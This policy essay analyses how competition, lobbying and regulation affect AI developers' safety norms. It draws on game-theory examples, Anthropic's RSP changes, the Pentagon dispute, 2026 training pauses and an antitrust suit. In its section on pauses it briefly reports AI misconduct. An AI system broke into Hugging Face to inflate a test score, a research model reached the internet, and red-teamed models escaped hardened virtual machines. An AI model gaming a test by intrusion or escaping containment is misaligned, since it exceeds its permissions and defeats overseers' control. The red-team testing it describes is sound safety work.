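Now suppose that officials dislike a safety norm, so keeping it halves the effect of a firm's spending. If only one firm keeps it, both firms spend $44.4 million. The firm that keeps the norm wins one time in three and nets $22.2 million, while its rival nets $88.9 million. If both keep it, the handicaps cancel out. The table gives a firm's net gain in millions of dollars.

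| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival drops the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the norm | 50.0 | 22.2 |
| Firm drops the norm | 88.9 | 50.0 |

Each firm earns more by dropping the norm, whatever its rival does. But when both have dropped it, each nets the same $50 million as when both kept it. Neither firm therefore has a commercial reason to restore the norm, and the people it protected bear the loss.

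The result reverses if the buyer values the norm highly. If keeping the norm doubled the effect of a firm's spending, a firm that kept it would net $88.9 million and a rival that dropped it would net $22.2 million. Profit from other customers can also reverse the result. If its rival has dropped the norm, a firm that keeps it makes $27.8 million less on this contract than if it dropped the norm too. The firm should therefore keep the norm if doing so earns more than that in extra profit from other customers.

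In this example, the norm is costly because officials prefer the laxer firm, not because firms can spend money on politics. Suppose that neither firm could spend anything and officials favoured the laxer firm by two to one. The firm that kept the norm would expect $66.7 million, against $100 million if it dropped the norm too. The penalty would be $33.3 million, which is larger than when both firms can spend. Political spending matters mainly if it can change the officials' preference.

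Political spending can also change the rules for both firms. A law imposing the norm on both would restore the even contest, which is worth $50 million to each. The law would be worth up to $27.8 million to a firm committed to the norm, and blocking it would be worth up to $38.9 million to its rival. The rival can therefore outbid the law's supporter, although an official who also weighs public welfare, as in Grossman and Helpman's model, might still refuse the higher bid. If several firms had dropped the norm, each might leave the lobbying against the law to the others.

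### When a weak rule is worse than none

A developer that cannot block a rule may settle for a weak one, and a weak rule can reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. Each can add safety at a cost, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

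An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can backfire. Two companies add safety to the same product. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, so the product's safety reaches 1.0 and each company nets 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, a level it already exceeds. The developer no longer needs to add any safety, because the specialist must reach 0.8 by itself. The developer then earns 0.8 without investing anything, which is more than 0.75. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the specialist's profit falls from 0.75 to 0.16. Laufer and colleagues found this effect in a wide range of settings, provided that, without the rule, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist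 would have made a profit.

A rule on both companies can instead raise safety and leave both earning more than they would without regulation. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the finished product 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and nets 1.2 in revenue minus 0.36 in costs, or 0.84. Without the rule, both invest too little because each receives only half the revenue that its own effort creates. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for a rule even if it shuts out no rivals.

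France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose AI write their own codes under the EU's AI Act, which would have left the binding duties mostly on companies further down the supply chain. This arrangement leads to poor outcomes in the model. But that result depends on customers paying for safety, so it applies better to reliability in a medical product than to a remote risk of catastrophe, which few buyers pay to reduce.

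*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal under which governments would license private regulators and AI companies would have to hire one. The regulators could pay for good detection tools or save the money. In the model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they caught destabilised the system. Companies behave safely when they see a capable regulator, so the regulator earns no bounties and investing in detection is no longer profitable.

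Bova and colleagues recommended always paying regulators, except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. Their preprint dates from March 2023, before the state laws on advanced AI. The scheme needs a government that can discover what its regulators missed. It also gives companies a way to lobby less visibly, by targeting the regulators' budget instead of the rule itself.

### What developers have done since February 2026

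The Pentagon dispute only partly resembles a race to the bottom, in which rivals would loosen their terms to win Anthropic's business. OpenAI accepted the general permission that Anthropic had refused, and Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified work. But Hegseth had already demanded such a clause from every supplier, so the pressure to loosen terms came from the buyer, and developers did not have to compete by offering looser ones. OpenAI also tightened its surveillance terms soon after signing.

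In the same week, Anthropic revised its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Dario Amodei. The policy governs how Anthropic tests and protects its models, not what the Pentagon may do with them, though the timing has invited suspicion. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause on 26 February.

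Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy implied Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level, and that version 3.0 dropped this language. The new version also turned some future duties, including protecting models against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Safeguards already in force stayed in place. The earlier promise had been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent protections.

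Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for loosening a safety commitment: tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers slowed down while others did not, less careful ones might take the lead. This is the most direct evidence for the race that Armstrong and colleagues described, since a developer cited its rivals' likely conduct as a reason for the change.

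It is much weaker evidence about political spending, which Anthropic did not mention. The super PAC Leading the Future may have contributed to the climate, but the Trump administration opposed AI regulation before the super PAC existed.

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to cut their own commitments. But they also noted that Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Anthropic has since revised the policy three times. Version 3.1, of 2 April, states that the company remains free to pause, and version 3.2, of 29 April, lets the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. These changes do not restore the earlier promise.

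The evidence on customers is mixed. Anthropic expected the government's measures to reduce its revenue by more than ten times the value of its Pentagon contract, so most of the expected loss would come from other customers. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that responsible practices can also attract recruits. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect.

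Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Refusing the Pentagon did not cut Anthropic off from investors either. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company listed its shares in November, less than two weeks before Amodei published the essay.

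In terms of the contest example, the norm was a handicap with one powerful buyer and an advantage with recruits, and possibly with some customers. A rival watching the dispute could measure the harm of exclusion by the Pentagon far more easily than the gains in hiring, because exclusion is quick and public, while the gains are spread over years and the evidence for them is largely Amodei's own account.

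Anthropic has multiplied its lobbying budget and donated twice to the pro-regulation nonprofit Public First Action. A developer determined to keep a costly norm has reason to spend money promoting a law that binds its rivals too. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if its rivals' behaviour was really the problem. The increased spending does not prove that Anthropic wanted to bind its rivals, because it had other reasons to lobby at the time. If a developer must match its opponents' spending to get its norm into law, the norm's survival depends on money as well as merit.

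### Pauses and the antitrust suit

Developers also slowed down in the second half of 2026, contrary to what a simple race model predicts. In late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The same month, an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face to try to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

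OpenAI paused some work again in August. Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. OpenAI paused for longer after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it now trains them without a live internet connection. Before describing this new setup in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

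These pauses followed failures, so they are weak evidence of whether the market rewards caution. They do show that a leading developer can stop for eleven days and resume. OpenAI also tightened its rules in the process, the opposite of what Williams and Freund had feared. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Anthropic's later delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*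 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose US leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay fits the race model better than it first seems. When capabilities are public, a leader can give up part of its lead to improve safety, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead. The model would be refuted only if developers kept slowing down with a rival close behind. The delay may also reduce danger only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a step in the right direction but not far enough, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay.

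Developers could avoid the race by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law is an obstacle. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require give paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The court has yet to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

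The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If courts adopt that position, developers that want a common standard will have to get it from the government, so the suit would push competition over safety further into politics.

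Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to reassure companies that want to collaborate on safety.

### Remedies and how they would work

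**Limits on executives' gifts.** Congress could extend the ban on political giving by federal contractors to their senior executives, for as long as the company is subject to the ban. This would have covered Greg Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC, because OpenAI already held a Pentagon contract. It would also have covered Amodei's gift to Public First's super PAC if Anthropic held a federal contract at the time.

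Such a ban would remove a reason to suspect favouritism without making norms any easier to keep. If a law capped each firm's spending at $10 million in the contest example, both firms would spend the full amount. A firm facing a laxer rival would net $56.7 million if it kept the norm and $90 million if it dropped it. The cap would save the firms a great deal of money, but keeping the norm would still cost a firm $33.3 million.

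The ban would also be easy to get around. A rule for contractors' officers would not cover investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who also fund Leading the Future. Spouses could still give, and so could nonprofits that do not name their donors. The Supreme Court allows limits on campaign money only to prevent corruption, so a ban would probably have the best chance in court if it applied only while a company was negotiating a contract, when the gift and the official act would be close together in time.

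**Norms in statute.** A statute can bind every supplier to a norm at once, whereas a contract binds only one and the buyer can go elsewhere. In the contest example, a statute restores the $50 million that each firm earned when both kept the norm. Congress could also regulate the buyer. If a statute forbade the Pentagon to analyse bulk data on Americans without a warrant, that limit would apply to every contract with an "any lawful use" clause, and no developer would have to ask for it. This would address the February dispute most directly, because the Pentagon could no longer escape the norm by changing suppliers.

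Both developers at the centre of the dispute now call for common rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal requirements for risk assessment, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Brockman also funds Leading the Future, whose aims are compatible with that call only if the shared standards are modest and override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas.

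Spending could do the most harm in that disagreement. A federal statute that replaced stricter state laws with weak duties would lower safety even though it bound every developer equally, and work by Laufer and colleagues suggests particular care with rules that apply only to companies adapting someone else's model. Statutes are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments faced with AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress could leave the technical detail to an agency that can update it faster, but developers would then lobby the agency. But access to one official should give a developer less influence over a statute than over a contract clause.

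The government could publish the usage restrictions in its AI contracts, with classified details removed. Outsiders cannot properly compare the companies' terms now because the government has redacted or withheld key parts of the contracts. Publication would not change what the Pentagon prefers, but it would let recruits, other customers and Congress see which norms each developer had kept, and these groups may reward developers for keeping them.

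Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but their result concerns information about capability. Published terms would show how cautious a developer is, not how close it is to winning. A rival could still use them to undercut the developer, since it would know which clause had lost the developer the deal. Publication would also have to include later amendments.
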